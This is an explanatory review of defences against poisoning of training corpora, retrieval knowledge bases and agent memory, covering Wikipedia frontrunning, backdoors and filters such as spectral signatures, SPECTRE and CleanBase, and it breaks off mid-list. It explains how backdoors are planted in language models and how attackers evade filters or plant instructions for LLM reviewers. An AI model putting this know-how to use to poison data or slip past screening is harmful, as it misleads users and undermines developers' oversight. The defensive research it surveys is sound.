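# Defences against data poisoning of knowledge bases and training corpora

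## How stored data is poisoned and where a defence can act

In data poisoning, an attacker adds, alters or deletes stored data so that an AI system that trains on it or consults it behaves as the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack in its taxonomy to 2006, when researchers used fake network traffic to mislead a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Another early attack put long runs of words from legitimate mail into spam, so that a filter trained on those messages blocked more legitimate mail.

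Since then, systems have come to use far more data, written by far more strangers. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that a model with 500 billion parameters needs 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text to make the best use of its computing budget. Nobody can check that much text by hand, so developers scrape it from the web and accept some noise.

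Stored data includes training corpora, knowledge bases and agent memory. A training corpus is the collection of documents or examples from which a model learns. The model does not use it after training. A knowledge base is a collection of documents that a deployed system searches when it answers a question. The system retrieves a few relevant passages and gives them to a language model with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Agent memory consists of notes that an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) saves during one task and reads in later ones.

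Authors differ on whether "poisoning" fits all of these. NIST reserves the word for the training stage and treats control over documents that a model reads at runtime as a separate capability. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies "knowledge poisoning" to planting text in a knowledge base or an agent's memory. The wider usage is more useful to a defender because an edit to one wiki page can end up in any of these stores.

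### The path of a write

For example, an attacker might want AI systems to give the wrong maximum dose of a medicine. The medicine has an article in an open online encyclopaedia, with a photograph of the tablets that is hosted on a small clinic's website.

At the source, anyone allowed to edit the encyclopaedia can change the text, and Wikipedia allows nearly everyone to edit. Whoever controls the clinic's web address can change the photograph, and that may not be the clinic. Domain names are registered for a limited period, so if the clinic forgets to renew, a stranger can buy the name and serve a different picture from the same address.

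A corpus builder then collects the article. Some builders publish a snapshot, a fixed copy of the content at one time, as Wikipedia and Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) regularly do. Others publish only an index, a list of web addresses with labels or captions, and each user has to download the content afresh. Builders choose an index because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. LAION-5B, a well-known index for training image models, lists five billion captioned images, which total several hundred terabytes.

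The content an index points to can change long after the index is published. The caption stays as the builder wrote it, but the new owner of the clinic's domain can alter what users download for as long as people use the index. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the builder and the user see different things at the same address.

With a snapshot, outsiders lose their access at the moment of copying, so everything depends on the state of the page at that moment. Write t for the time of the copy, t̂ for the time of the malicious edit and Δ for the detection time, here the time that moderators take to find the edit and reverse it. The edit gets into the snapshot if

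t − Δ ≤ t̂ ≤ t.

Suppose a snapshot copies a page at noon and moderators reverse malicious edits ten minutes after they are made. They remove an edit made at 11:30 before the copy, so it does no harm. An edit made at 11:55 enters the snapshot, and reversing it at 12:05 repairs only the live page. Timing an edit this way is called frontrunning, and it requires the attacker to predict when the page will be copied. When Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia, this was predictable to within a minute because the snapshot software visited articles in a documented order.

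After data is collected, the people who could poison it are mostly colleagues and suppliers. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists employees and contractors with access to the files, data brokers who sell ready-made collections, and crowdworkers who label examples. Software also removes duplicates and standardises formats at this stage, which can erase small irregularities that would have revealed a forgery. Developers later adjust the model using much smaller sets of example answers and human ratings, which Hershkovitz considers easier to influence because they are narrower.

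Organisations therefore need to make sure that third-party data is sound when it arrives and that nobody can compromise it afterwards. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends both.

If a company loads the same article into a knowledge base, the path is shorter. Xu and colleagues divide it into six stages:

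1. External sources hold the raw text.
2. Ingestion and indexing cut the text into chunks and turn each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning close together.
3. Retrieval picks out candidate passages for a question and ranks them.
4. Context assembly puts the chosen passages into the model's prompt.
5. The model generates an answer.
6. The system delivers the answer, and its operators repair whatever went wrong.

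A defender could act at any of these points, but research covers them unevenly. Of the 64 papers in the survey that mainly present attacks, 42 cover attacks that plant text in the store before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 papers that mainly present defences cover that stage. The rest present defences that act later, on the passages the system fetches or on how it uses them, or that guard against leaks of private records. Counts of papers don't show how often each attack happens, but these suggest that defence research has neglected the store itself.

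An agent writes its own memory, so an outsider who can give it text to read may get it to save a false note. That note then affects what the agent retrieves, plans and does in later tasks.

### What a defender can take back

Once someone finds the false dose in a knowledge base, an administrator can delete the record. Searches will then no longer return it, provided that the index has been updated and no second copy exists. Deleting the record does not correct the answer for people who have already read it.

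A trained model has no such record to delete. Training on the article slightly adjusted a very large set of numerical parameters, and those adjustments are mixed with the ones from every other document. The developer can train again without the article, which is expensive, or try to correct the model's behaviour with further training, which may not work. NIST reports research in which backdoors, a kind of planted behaviour described below, survived both later fine-tuning by other users and extra safety training. Other developers may also go on using the poisoned snapshot years after the encyclopaedia has corrected the page.

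Agent memory falls somewhere between a knowledge base and a training corpus. An operator can delete a false note, but the agent may already have acted on it or written further notes based on it. Hershkovitz points out that some organisations feed retrieved documents back into later rounds of training, so a bad record that somebody could have deleted from the knowledge base becomes part of the model.

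A knowledge base is easier to repair than a training corpus, but defenders have less time to catch poisoned data before it is used. A write to a knowledge base may reach users as soon as the software has indexed it, whereas there is usually some time between collecting a training corpus and using it.

### General damage, chosen answers and backdoors

In an availability attack, the attacker tries to make a system worse at everything until people stop using it. The poisoned spam filter is an example. NIST considers these attacks usually detectable because they lower ordinary accuracy scores, but a developer would much rather find the problem before paying for training.

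A targeted attack changes the answers to a few chosen questions and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, a model could give the wrong dose for one medicine and still pass a test on a thousand others. NIST calls such attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, which might be a sticker in a photograph or an odd phrase in a question. The attacker needs access to the training data and later to the input, but the model behaves normally for everyone who does not know the trigger, including testers. In experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

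None of these aims requires training, since passages planted in a knowledge base can also cause refusals, change a chosen answer or come up only when a question contains a trigger. Attacks differ in how much the attacker must know beforehand. Xu and colleagues separate attacks on a fixed list of known questions from attacks on whole families of future ones, such as any question about a given company. A defender can test known questions one by one but cannot list every future one, and only 2 of the 56 defence papers in the survey deal with targets that broad.

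### Overt vandalism and covert changes

Replacing an article about a medicine with obscenities is an overt change, which the first reader will notice. A covert change is a malicious write made to look legitimate to reviewers and filters, such as raising the medicine's maximum dose from four tablets to six and adding a respectable-looking reference. In labelled data, covert poisoning is called clean-label poisoning. The attacker alters an example slightly but leaves its correct label in place, so checking the labels does not reveal the change.

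Wikipedia's editors are good at removing overt vandalism. Carlini and colleagues cite research in which editors reversed vandalism within a few minutes on average. That average can only include vandalism that somebody found, so it provides little evidence about subtle changes, such as a dose changed from four to six. Hershkovitz argues that moderation tools struggle with slow, coordinated campaigns, in which each edit is grammatical and plausible and only the combined effect of many edits across related pages changes the overall account.

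How well an attacker must hide poisoned data depends on how the data is checked. Early attacks on small, hand-checked corpora altered examples in ways the checkers could not see. Carlini and colleagues observe that attackers need no such care with a raw scrape of the web. Frontrunning lets even crude vandalism through, because the attacker times the edit to be collected before anyone reverts it. Fluent text that fits its surroundings is hard for software to catch, since many filters look for documents that stand out.

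The extent of such poisoning is uncertain. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Three years later Hershkovitz described systematic pro-Kremlin editing of Wikipedia as a documented campaign, but still called attacks on the training of deployed language models largely theoretical. An edit is fairly easy to document, but it is much harder to show that it changed a particular model.

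### Scoring a filter and an attack

Most arguments about defences depend on a few rates. In an invented example, a knowledge base holds 10,000 clean records and 20 poisoned ones, and a filter flags 18 of the poisoned records and 100 of the clean ones. The filter's true positive rate, the share of poisoned records it flags, is 18/20, or 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of clean records it flags, is 100/10,000, or 1%.

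Because poison is rare, even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real finds. If a filter catches 18 poisoned records but also flags 1% of 10,000 clean documents, a reviewer has 118 records to check, of which fewer than one in six is poisoned. With a billion clean documents, the same rate would produce ten million false alarms.

The attack success rate measures something else, namely the share of test cases in which the poisoned system does what the attacker wanted. Say that testers ask 50 questions about the medicine and get the false dose 40 times, a rate of 80%. They run the filter, delete the 18 poisoned records that it caught, and ask again. If the two survivors happen to be the passages that the system likes to fetch, the false dose might still come back 30 times, or 60%. The filter removed nine tenths of the poison and a quarter of the harm. (A careful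 tester also puts the 50 questions to a clean system, which will get some of them wrong without anyone's help.)

### Five views and four questions

Defenders disagree about which stage to defend. Builders of large corpora tend to favour screening, in which software removes suspicious documents before training. Wiki communities lean towards delaying edits, or having a trusted editor approve them, before anything downstream uses them. Security agencies put provenance first. The NSA recommends cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that change whenever the file does), digital signatures and a ledger of changes that nobody can rewrite. Researchers on certified robustness assume that some poison will get in, so they design systems in which a few bad records cannot change an answer, ideally with a mathematical proof. Model auditors inspect the finished system for signs of tampering, then trace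 the cause and repair the damage.

An organisation with enough money could do all of this, and NIST lists measures of several of these kinds together. The disagreement is about which measures to rely on, and it involves four questions. Can anyone tell covert poison from clean data? How little poison is enough to do harm? How long should a system wait before using newly written data, given that the delay also holds back honest corrections? And does review still work when AI agents write the data, perhaps faster than people can read it?

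## The case for screening data with anomaly detection

The simplest argument for screening is that a developer who removes a poisoned document before training doesn't have to undo its effects on the model.

Screening is also automatic, which is necessary at web scale. Developers already run programs over scraped text to delete duplicates, so they can add an anomaly filter to the same process.

A filter examines the text itself, so the developer does not need to trust whoever supplied it. If an attacker breaks into a clinic's website and changes a dose listed there, records of origin will correctly show that the page came from the clinic, but a filter might detect that something is wrong with it. Filters can also be applied to text from the open web, where most writers have no identity that a corpus builder could check.

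Even an imperfect filter can help. Large corpora repeat most facts many times, so removing some clean documents by mistake usually does little harm. To get past the filter, an attacker may also have to plant fewer or blander documents, which can weaken the attack.

### Testing what each example does

An early defence of this kind came from work on spam. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a popular spam filter, by filling spam with ordinary words. When these messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

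Their defence, "reject on negative impact", measures the harm that each new message does:

1. Draw 20 emails for training and 50 for testing from the pool that the filter already has.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails, and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more of the 50 test emails the second filter gets wrong.
4. Do this for five separate draws and take the average.
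5. Leave the message out of training if the average harm is large.

On average, each attack message reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between those numbers caught every attack message and flagged none of the 120 ordinary ones. The experiment was small, and Nelson and colleagues call it preliminary. They also drew their test emails from the general pool. A developer would do better to use vetted emails, because poison among the test emails could mask the damage.

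The defence failed against a narrower attack meant to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Training on the attack messages had little effect on how the filter classified the 50 test emails, so the test showed nothing unusual. Backdoors escape detection for a similar reason. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) point out that a developer has no test examples that contain the secret trigger. They add that such methods retrain the model about as many times as there are training examples. That is feasible for a small spam filter but impractical for a large neural network.

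### Counting words and measuring surprise

Filters that need less computation examine only the words. A word-frequency filter counts the words in a document and compares the counts with what is normal for the collection. *TriShieldRAG*, a defence for knowledge bases described below, uses two such measures: the number of distinct words divided by the total, and the share taken by the most common word. A normal page of 200 words might have 120 distinct ones, a ratio of 0.6. A page of the same length stuffed with a medicine's name so that searches will find it might have only 40, a ratio of 0.2, with the name making up a quarter of the text.

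Counts like these would have exposed the attack on SpamBayes. When the attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined. But Nelson and colleagues note that an attacker could adjust the emails to get past checks on length or word distribution.

Filters can also count words across a whole corpus. In one test, Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a classifier of film reviews by adding a made-up signature to positive reviews and labelling them negative. A filter that looks for words closely tied to one label would find that signature at once. Kim and Lee (2026) observe in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* that this approach needs labels, so it works for classifiers but not for the free text used to train language models.

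A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the document and, at each word, gives the probability p that it had assigned to that word. For N words,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

Four words with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 have a perplexity of about 2.8. If an attacker inserts a nonsense word with a probability of one in 10,000, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 14.5. The filter drops documents whose perplexity is above some threshold. Unusual but harmless text, such as poetry, tables of part numbers or a language that the model handles poorly, also scores high.

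A related method, ONION, leaves out each word in turn, then removes those whose absence makes the text much less surprising. Kim and Lee tested it on the language model Llama2-7B after poisoning a fifth of its 52,000 instruction examples to plant a backdoor, which made the model abusive whenever the trigger appeared. They ran ONION on the questions put to the trained model, so the results show what a perplexity test can detect but are only indirect evidence about cleaning a corpus.

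| Trigger | Attack success without ONION | Attack success with ONION |
|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 83.5% | 29.4% |
| A fixed, ordinary sentence | 96.3% | 80.6% |
| A grammatical pattern | 96.3% | 86.6% |
| The style of another language model | 83.5% | 53.7% |

ONION worked best against the rare-word trigger, the kind it is designed to detect. Most attacks triggered by a fluent sentence still succeeded, because such a sentence contains no unusual words to flag. In a variant with a different model, Qwen3-8B, and a backdoor that made it refuse to answer, the attack succeeded more often with ONION than without it (61% against 42%).

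### Asking a language model to read the data

A language model can also review documents. The developer writes instructions that describe what counts as suspicious, gives the model one document at a time and asks for a verdict or a score. The pipeline then drops the documents that score badly, or passes them to a slower and more capable model. Unlike a word count, this review can take account of meaning. The model might flag the new figure because the usual maximum dose is four tablets, or because the figure contradicts the table further down the page.

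Using a model to review training data takes far more computation than counting words, but the amount need not be prohibitive. Processing a text takes a model roughly a third of the computation that training on it would take, so even a reviewer as large as the model being trained would add only about a third to the total. Most developers would use a smaller reviewer, which would add less.

A weakness is that the reviewer has to read the attacker's text, which can contain instructions meant for the reviewer. It also checks each document separately. In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested existing detectors of planted instructions and found that they did much worse when the attacker paraphrased the instructions or left them out. A single plausible false fact, such as a wrong dose, contains no instruction, and a reviewer that does not already know the right dose has little evidence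 that the fact is false.

### Activation clustering

Some filters use a neural network's activations, which are the numbers its internal units produce as it processes a document or image. The activations from one layer form a list called the input's representation. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to have similar representations.

Chen and colleagues use this to look for backdoors. In one example, an attacker puts a sticker on pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limits. The network learns to call both these pictures and real speed-limit signs "speed limit", but for different reasons. Real signs have the features of a speed limit, while the poisoned pictures have those of a stop sign plus a sticker. Activation clustering separates the two groups:

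1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the examples by label and compress each list of activations to about ten numbers.
4. Split the examples under each label into two clusters with k-means, a standard method that puts nearby points together.
5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

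The last step matters because k-means always returns two clusters, even from clean data. The images under a clean label usually split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, whereas poisoned images tend to form a small cluster of their own. A more reliable test is to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the removed images. If it classifies most of the "speed limit" images as stop signs, they are probably poisoned.

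When a tenth of the data was poisoned, the method separated poisoned images of handwritten digits from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. But poison made up between 10% and 33% of the examples under the attacked labels in these tests, and an attacker on the open web is unlikely to control even a thousandth of that share.

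### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) also start from a network trained on the untrusted data. They look for the direction in which the representations vary most, rather than splitting the examples into clusters. They expect the poisoned examples to lie far from the clean ones along some direction, because a trigger is a very strong clue to the label and the network amplifies it.

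For each label, the algorithm works as follows. Write R(xᵢ) for the representation of example i.

1. Compute the mean representation, R̂, and subtract it from every R(xᵢ). This centres the data.
2. Stack the centred representations as the rows of a matrix M.
3. Find the top right singular vector v of M, the direction of unit length along which the centred examples are most spread out.
4. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)², its squared projection on v.
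5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples that the defender expects.

The developer then trains a new network from scratch on what remains.

Suppose five examples share a label, and each representation has two numbers. Four are clean and one, E, is poisoned. Their mean is (2, 2).

| Example | Representation | After centring | Score |
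|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | 2 |
| B | (2, 0) | (0, −2) | 2 |
| C | (0, 0) | (−2, −2) | 8 |
| D | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| E (poisoned) | (6, 6) | (4, 4) | 32 |

The centred points spread out most along the diagonal, so v is (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71). The projection of E on v is 4 × 0.71 + 4 × 0.71, about 5.7, and its square is 32. A defender who expects one poisoned example removes 1.5 examples, rounded up to two, which here are E and the clean example C.

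The method discards some clean images by design. Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. A defender who expects up to 250 poisoned images removes 375 under every label, or 3,750 in all. If the attacker did add 250, at least 3,500 of the removed images are clean, a false positive rate of 7%. Networks retrained on the remaining images still classified ordinary test images about as well as before.

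In one experiment, the attacker added 250 pictures of planes, each with one altered pixel, and labelled them as birds. The network then classified 74% of test planes with that pixel as birds. The filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned pictures, but after retraining the attack worked only 2% of the time, close to the 1.2% error of a network trained without poisoned data. In most of the other experiments, the filter missed ten or fewer. The method failed when Tran and colleagues applied it directly to the pixels, so it needs the representations.

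They also prove that removing the top scores separates the two groups almost perfectly if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and σ² is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. The means must be about 11σ apart when 5% of the data is poisoned, and about 2,450σ apart when one example in a million is poisoned. The method can still succeed when this condition isn't met, but the proof offers little assurance that it will find a few hundred poisoned documents in a web scrape.

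Activation clustering and spectral signatures both weaken the argument from timing. Both need a network already trained on the suspect data, so the developer has to pay for one training run before they can protect the next. A small network would make that first run cheaper, but it might not learn the same backdoor as the large one. Both methods also sort examples by label, and most text in a language model's training corpus has none. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code, where every attack tested reached 100% success with as little as 1% of the data poisoned. It still begins by training a model on the untrusted code.

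### What SPECTRE improves

The direction of greatest spread does not always separate poison from clean data. If A moves to (−4, 6) and B to (6, −4) in the small example, the mean is still (2, 2), but the clean examples now spread most along the other diagonal, so v points along that diagonal instead. A and B each score 50 and E scores 0, so the filter removes two clean examples and keeps the poison.

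*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by estimating how the clean data varies and rescaling everything so that the clean data varies equally in all directions, a step called whitening. In the changed example, the clean points have a standard deviation of 5 along one diagonal and 1 along the other. If we measure each point from the clean mean and divide by the standard deviation in each direction, all four clean points have a squared distance of 2 from the centre, and E has one of 50.

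This example uses the mean and spread of the clean points, but a defender does not know which points are clean. SPECTRE therefore uses robust statistics, methods whose estimates change little when a small part of the data is malicious. These methods need many examples for each dimension, so SPECTRE first compresses the representations. A projection on one direction can miss poison that stands out in several directions, while total distance from the centre picks up a lot of harmless variation, so SPECTRE uses a score that lies between the two.

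Hayase and colleagues compared the filters on CIFAR-10, where the attacker wanted the model to classify trucks with one altered pixel as deer. The figures are attack success rates after filtering and retraining.

| Poisoned images | No filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 82.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 90.4% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
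| 125 | 62.7% | 84.2% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the two older filters removed clean images of deer and left the poison in place, so poison made up a larger share of the remaining images. Spectral signatures also failed here with 250 poisoned images, although Tran and colleagues had mostly succeeded with that number. The two teams used different triggers and mostly different pairs of labels. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker has planted can't tell which result to expect.

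SPECTRE also caught all the poison in tests where the poisoned images were correctly labelled, so a person checking labels would have noticed nothing. In one test, spectral signatures found 1 of 125 poisoned images, activation clustering found 17, and SPECTRE found all of them. This is good evidence that some poison that a person would miss still leaves a trace inside the network. However, none of these attacks was designed to defeat SPECTRE, and the smallest dose in these tests, 62 images, still equalled more than 1% of the clean images with the target label.

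### The base-rate problem

The results are worse for a corpus of realistic size. Suppose it holds 260 million documents and 250 are poisoned, the number that planted a backdoor in experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. Suppose also that the filter has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, which is optimistic for covert poison.

- It flags 0.99 × 250 poisoned documents, or about 248, and misses two or three.
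- It flags 0.01 × 259,999,750 clean documents, or about 2.6 million.

Only about one flagged document in 10,500 is poisoned, but deleting every flagged document would remove almost all the poison and only 1% of the corpus. A developer can tolerate that loss, which is probably the best argument for screening a training corpus. However, a filter for unusual text first removes documents written in dialects and small languages or about rare diseases, and the corpus may have few others like them.

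People could not realistically review the 2.6 million flagged documents instead. Checking a doubtful claim against a reference might take ten minutes, and at that pace the review would take about 433,000 hours, or 240 years of full-time work. Each reviewer would come across roughly one poisoned document a year, and would probably be checking less carefully by then.

A second filter would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would flag about 245 of the poisoned documents again but only 26,000 of the clean ones, which people could review in about two and a half working years. In practice, the two filters are likely to wrongly flag some of the same unusual pages, so the number of clean documents to review would be higher. Reducing false alarms to 2,600 with one filter would require a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

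All of this assumes that the filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents. If the poison is subtle enough that the filter catches only half of them, 125 stay in the corpus, and the developer has still discarded 2.6 million clean documents.

### Screening documents on entry to a knowledge base

A knowledge base is smaller than a training corpus and easier to screen, but discarding documents from it does more harm. A hospital may have only one leaflet on a rare medicine, and a filter that deletes it damages the knowledge base, which is part of what an attacker wants. However, hospital staff might be able to review a few dozen flagged documents a week.

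*TriShieldRAG* (2026) includes an "ingest guard" that gives each new document three suspicion scores between 0 and 1. The scores are based on the two word measures described above and the distance between the document's embedding and the centre of the collection. The work per document does not grow with the size of the knowledge base, so the guard could run on every write.

However, distance from the centre may be an unreliable way to detect planted text. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a planted passage must be close in meaning to the question it targets, or the system will never retrieve it. So a false page about a medicine's dose will probably be close to the genuine pages about that medicine.

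CleanBase turns this requirement against the attacker. Jin and colleagues observed that attackers usually plant several passages for the same question, so that the system retrieves more than one of them. The passages therefore resemble one another closely. CleanBase looks for such groups before the knowledge base goes into use:

1. Turn every document into an embedding and link it to its k nearest neighbours.
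2. Take a sample of the links and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarity scores.
3. Delete every link with a similarity below μ + zσ, where z sets how unusual a link must be to survive.
4. Flag every clique, a group of at least three documents in which each is linked to all the others.

If the mean similarity is 0.60, the standard deviation is 0.08 and z is 3, only links above 0.84 are kept. Five planted pages with pairwise similarities around 0.9 would form a clique. Two legitimate leaflets that closely resemble each other would not, because a pair is too small to count as one.

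Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase on six datasets against seven attacks and report that it rarely missed poisoned documents or flagged clean ones. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one document, removing the flagged documents cut the success rate of a well-known attack from 97% to 6%. Attackers could largely avoid detection by using fewer or less similar documents, but their attacks then worked less often. This suggests that a filter can be worth having even when an attacker knows how to evade it.

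CleanBase does not stop an attacker who needs only one or two documents, since those cannot form a clique. An attacker who edits an existing article, as in the dose example, leaves just one poisoned document. Honest near-copies, such as three editions of the same leaflet, can also form cliques and be wrongly flagged. Jin and colleagues found that such mistakes did little harm because other documents held the same information. But CleanBase flags the whole clique, so the information survives only if a document outside the clique repeats it.

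Whether an error rate counts as low also depends on the size of the collection. In a preliminary study, Jin and colleagues added 500 malicious documents, five for each of 100 questions, to the 2.68 million clean ones in the Natural Questions dataset. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 2,680 of the clean documents, over five times the number of malicious ones.

A filter that blocks nearly everything will miss almost no poison, so developers should ask for the false positive rate whenever someone advertises a detection rate. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) compared filters for retrieved passages and found that their false positive rates differed by a factor of more than 100, although all of them missed almost no poison. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) reports an average false positive rate of 24% for its own filter on clean passages.

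## The case for holding writes and reviewing protected sources

A filter classifies a document by its text, usually within moments of its arrival. A write hold, a waiting period between a change and its use by the AI system, gives people time to notice what the filter missed. If the change is to a page on a clinic's website, for example, a pharmacist may read the page, a patient may complain about it, or the clinic may discover that someone has broken into the site. These people don't need a general method for recognising poisoned data. A pharmacist who knows the medicine can tell that a change in its maximum dose from four tablets to six is wrong.

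Reviewers can also use evidence outside the text. They can check what else the same account has edited and whether the cited reference really gives the new figure. Comparing the page with yesterday's version may expose an odd change that would look ordinary in the finished article.

The price is that honest corrections wait too, and that somebody has to do the reviewing.

### Snapshots that keep what editors remove

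Wikipedia is the best-studied case, because volunteers review its edits continuously and model developers use a lot of its text. Carlini and colleagues note that it supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 language model. Newer models train on far more text from elsewhere, but *Wikimedia data for AI* (2024) reports that developers often still give English Wikipedia extra weight.

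Frontrunning works because those volunteers can repair the live page but not a snapshot that already exists. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a well-timed edit could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles if nothing else had stopped it. That is over 390,000 of more than six million articles.

The paper describes copying times as predictable to the minute, but in its tests an attacker could only count on making an edit within about an hour of the copy. That was close enough for some edits to be copied before they were reversed, since about 32% of reversals took longer than an hour.

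The estimate is much lower than 32% because Carlini and colleagues made conservative assumptions about which edits the software would copy. They knew only an interval within which it had copied each article. They assumed that any edit made after the start of that interval was too late, and for earlier edits they counted only the chance that the edit would survive to the end of the interval.

The true figure could still be lower, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts, which would probably stop an attack on hundreds of thousands of articles at once. It could be higher for a single article, because a determined attacker could try again after each reversal. Carlini and colleagues made no malicious edits, for ethical reasons, so the estimate comes from edit records alone.

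Smaller Wikipedia editions were often more exposed. Of the 35 other languages in the study, 22 had a higher rate than English. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. The software copies a small edition quickly and at a steady pace, so the timing is easier to predict. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because many languages have less text from other sources.

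### Making a malicious write survive longer

A malicious edit enters the snapshot only if the time between the edit and the copy, d = t − t̂, is no longer than the detection time Δ. The defender therefore tries to make d > Δ, so that a malicious edit is detected before it can do lasting harm.

Carlini and colleagues propose two ways to achieve this. One is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't tell when the software will reach a given page. Suppose the copying takes 24 hours and moderators need 2.5 hours to reverse an edit, which was the average on English Wikipedia. (Half of all reversals came within about five minutes, but the slow ones pull up the average.) The edit is then on the page for 2.5 of the 24 hours, and the chance that the software copies it is 2.5/24, or about 10.4%. The share of articles that escape is

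1 − Δ/(tₙ − t₀),

where t₀ and tₙ are the times at which the software copies the first and the last article. This gives 89.6%, which appears as 89.5% in the paper. Spreading the work over three days would raise it to 96.5%. The English snapshot already took nearly a day, so a random order alone would have added little delay.

The calculation assumes that the attacker makes the edit only once. Someone with a supply of fresh accounts could restore the edit after every reversal, and each attempt would add another 2.5 hours of exposure. Ten attempts would cover the whole day. Random order also doesn't help against a false dose that nobody notices for a week, because the software will copy it whatever order it uses.

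The other, more thorough remedy is for the publisher to hold the copy for a period T longer than Δ, apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime, and then release the snapshot. In the earlier example, a moderator reversed the malicious edit at 12:05, five minutes after the noon copy. With a one-day hold, the publisher would apply that correction to the copy and release a snapshot with the right text at noon the next day.

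Other people's edits stay out of the frozen copy, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete true statements or undo good corrections. This also makes fresh accounts much less useful, since nothing they write after noon can reach the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a hold of one day would leave a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot as a hold of five minutes. For a snapshot that developers may use for years, a day's delay costs very little. (The right length is much harder to choose for data that people need at once.)

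Both remedies depend on honest moderators who notice the edit in time. Detection time varies by page, so an attacker can choose an article that few people watch, or a language with few moderators. Holding a change longer won't help if it looks valid to everyone who reads it.

### What Wikimedia has changed since

Carlini and colleagues told researchers at Wikimedia about the problem before publishing, and the Wikimedia researchers acknowledged it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has since rebuilt much of its snapshot system, apparently for other reasons.

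In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation decided to publish snapshots once a month instead of twice and to introduce a new export process, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry on Wikimedia Phabricator, where its engineers track their work. Another entry, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, gives the purpose as guaranteeing a level of service and switching off the old export. The new process uses a table of current page versions that the engineers update daily, according to *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. None of the three entries mentions poisoning, a random copying order or a hold.

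Monthly publication gives an attacker fewer chances to time an edit, but it doesn't make any one of them harder to exploit. The daily table may have changed the timing an attacker needs, since an edit now has to be on the page when the table takes it in. It is unclear whether outsiders can predict that moment, so we can't assume that the 6.5% estimate still holds or that Wikimedia has fixed the problem.

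A hold on official snapshots would also leave other routes into training sets open. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, notes that Wikipedia text may reach training sets more often through larger collections such as Common Crawl than through the snapshots. A web crawler copies the page that readers see, including any malicious edit on it at the time.

### Protecting pages and reviewing edits

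Wikipedia can also stop some malicious edits before readers or crawlers see them. On the English edition, administrators can protect a page at several levels. Semi-protection blocks people without accounts and those whose accounts are less than four days old or have fewer than ten edits. A stricter level requires an account at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits, and full protection lets only administrators edit. Protection is simple to apply, but it also blocks honest newcomers, such as a pharmacist trying to correct a wrong dose.

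English Wikipedia uses a gentler system, called pending changes, on a small number of pages. Anyone can edit them, but changes by new or unregistered users wait for a reviewer's approval. Until then, ordinary readers see the last accepted version.

Several other editions apply the same idea to most or all of their articles through software called FlaggedRevs, which the Wikimedia Foundation developed with its German chapter. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, describe how it usually works:

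1. The software divides editors into trusted and untrusted groups. People without accounts are always untrusted.
2. An edit by a trusted user appears at once.
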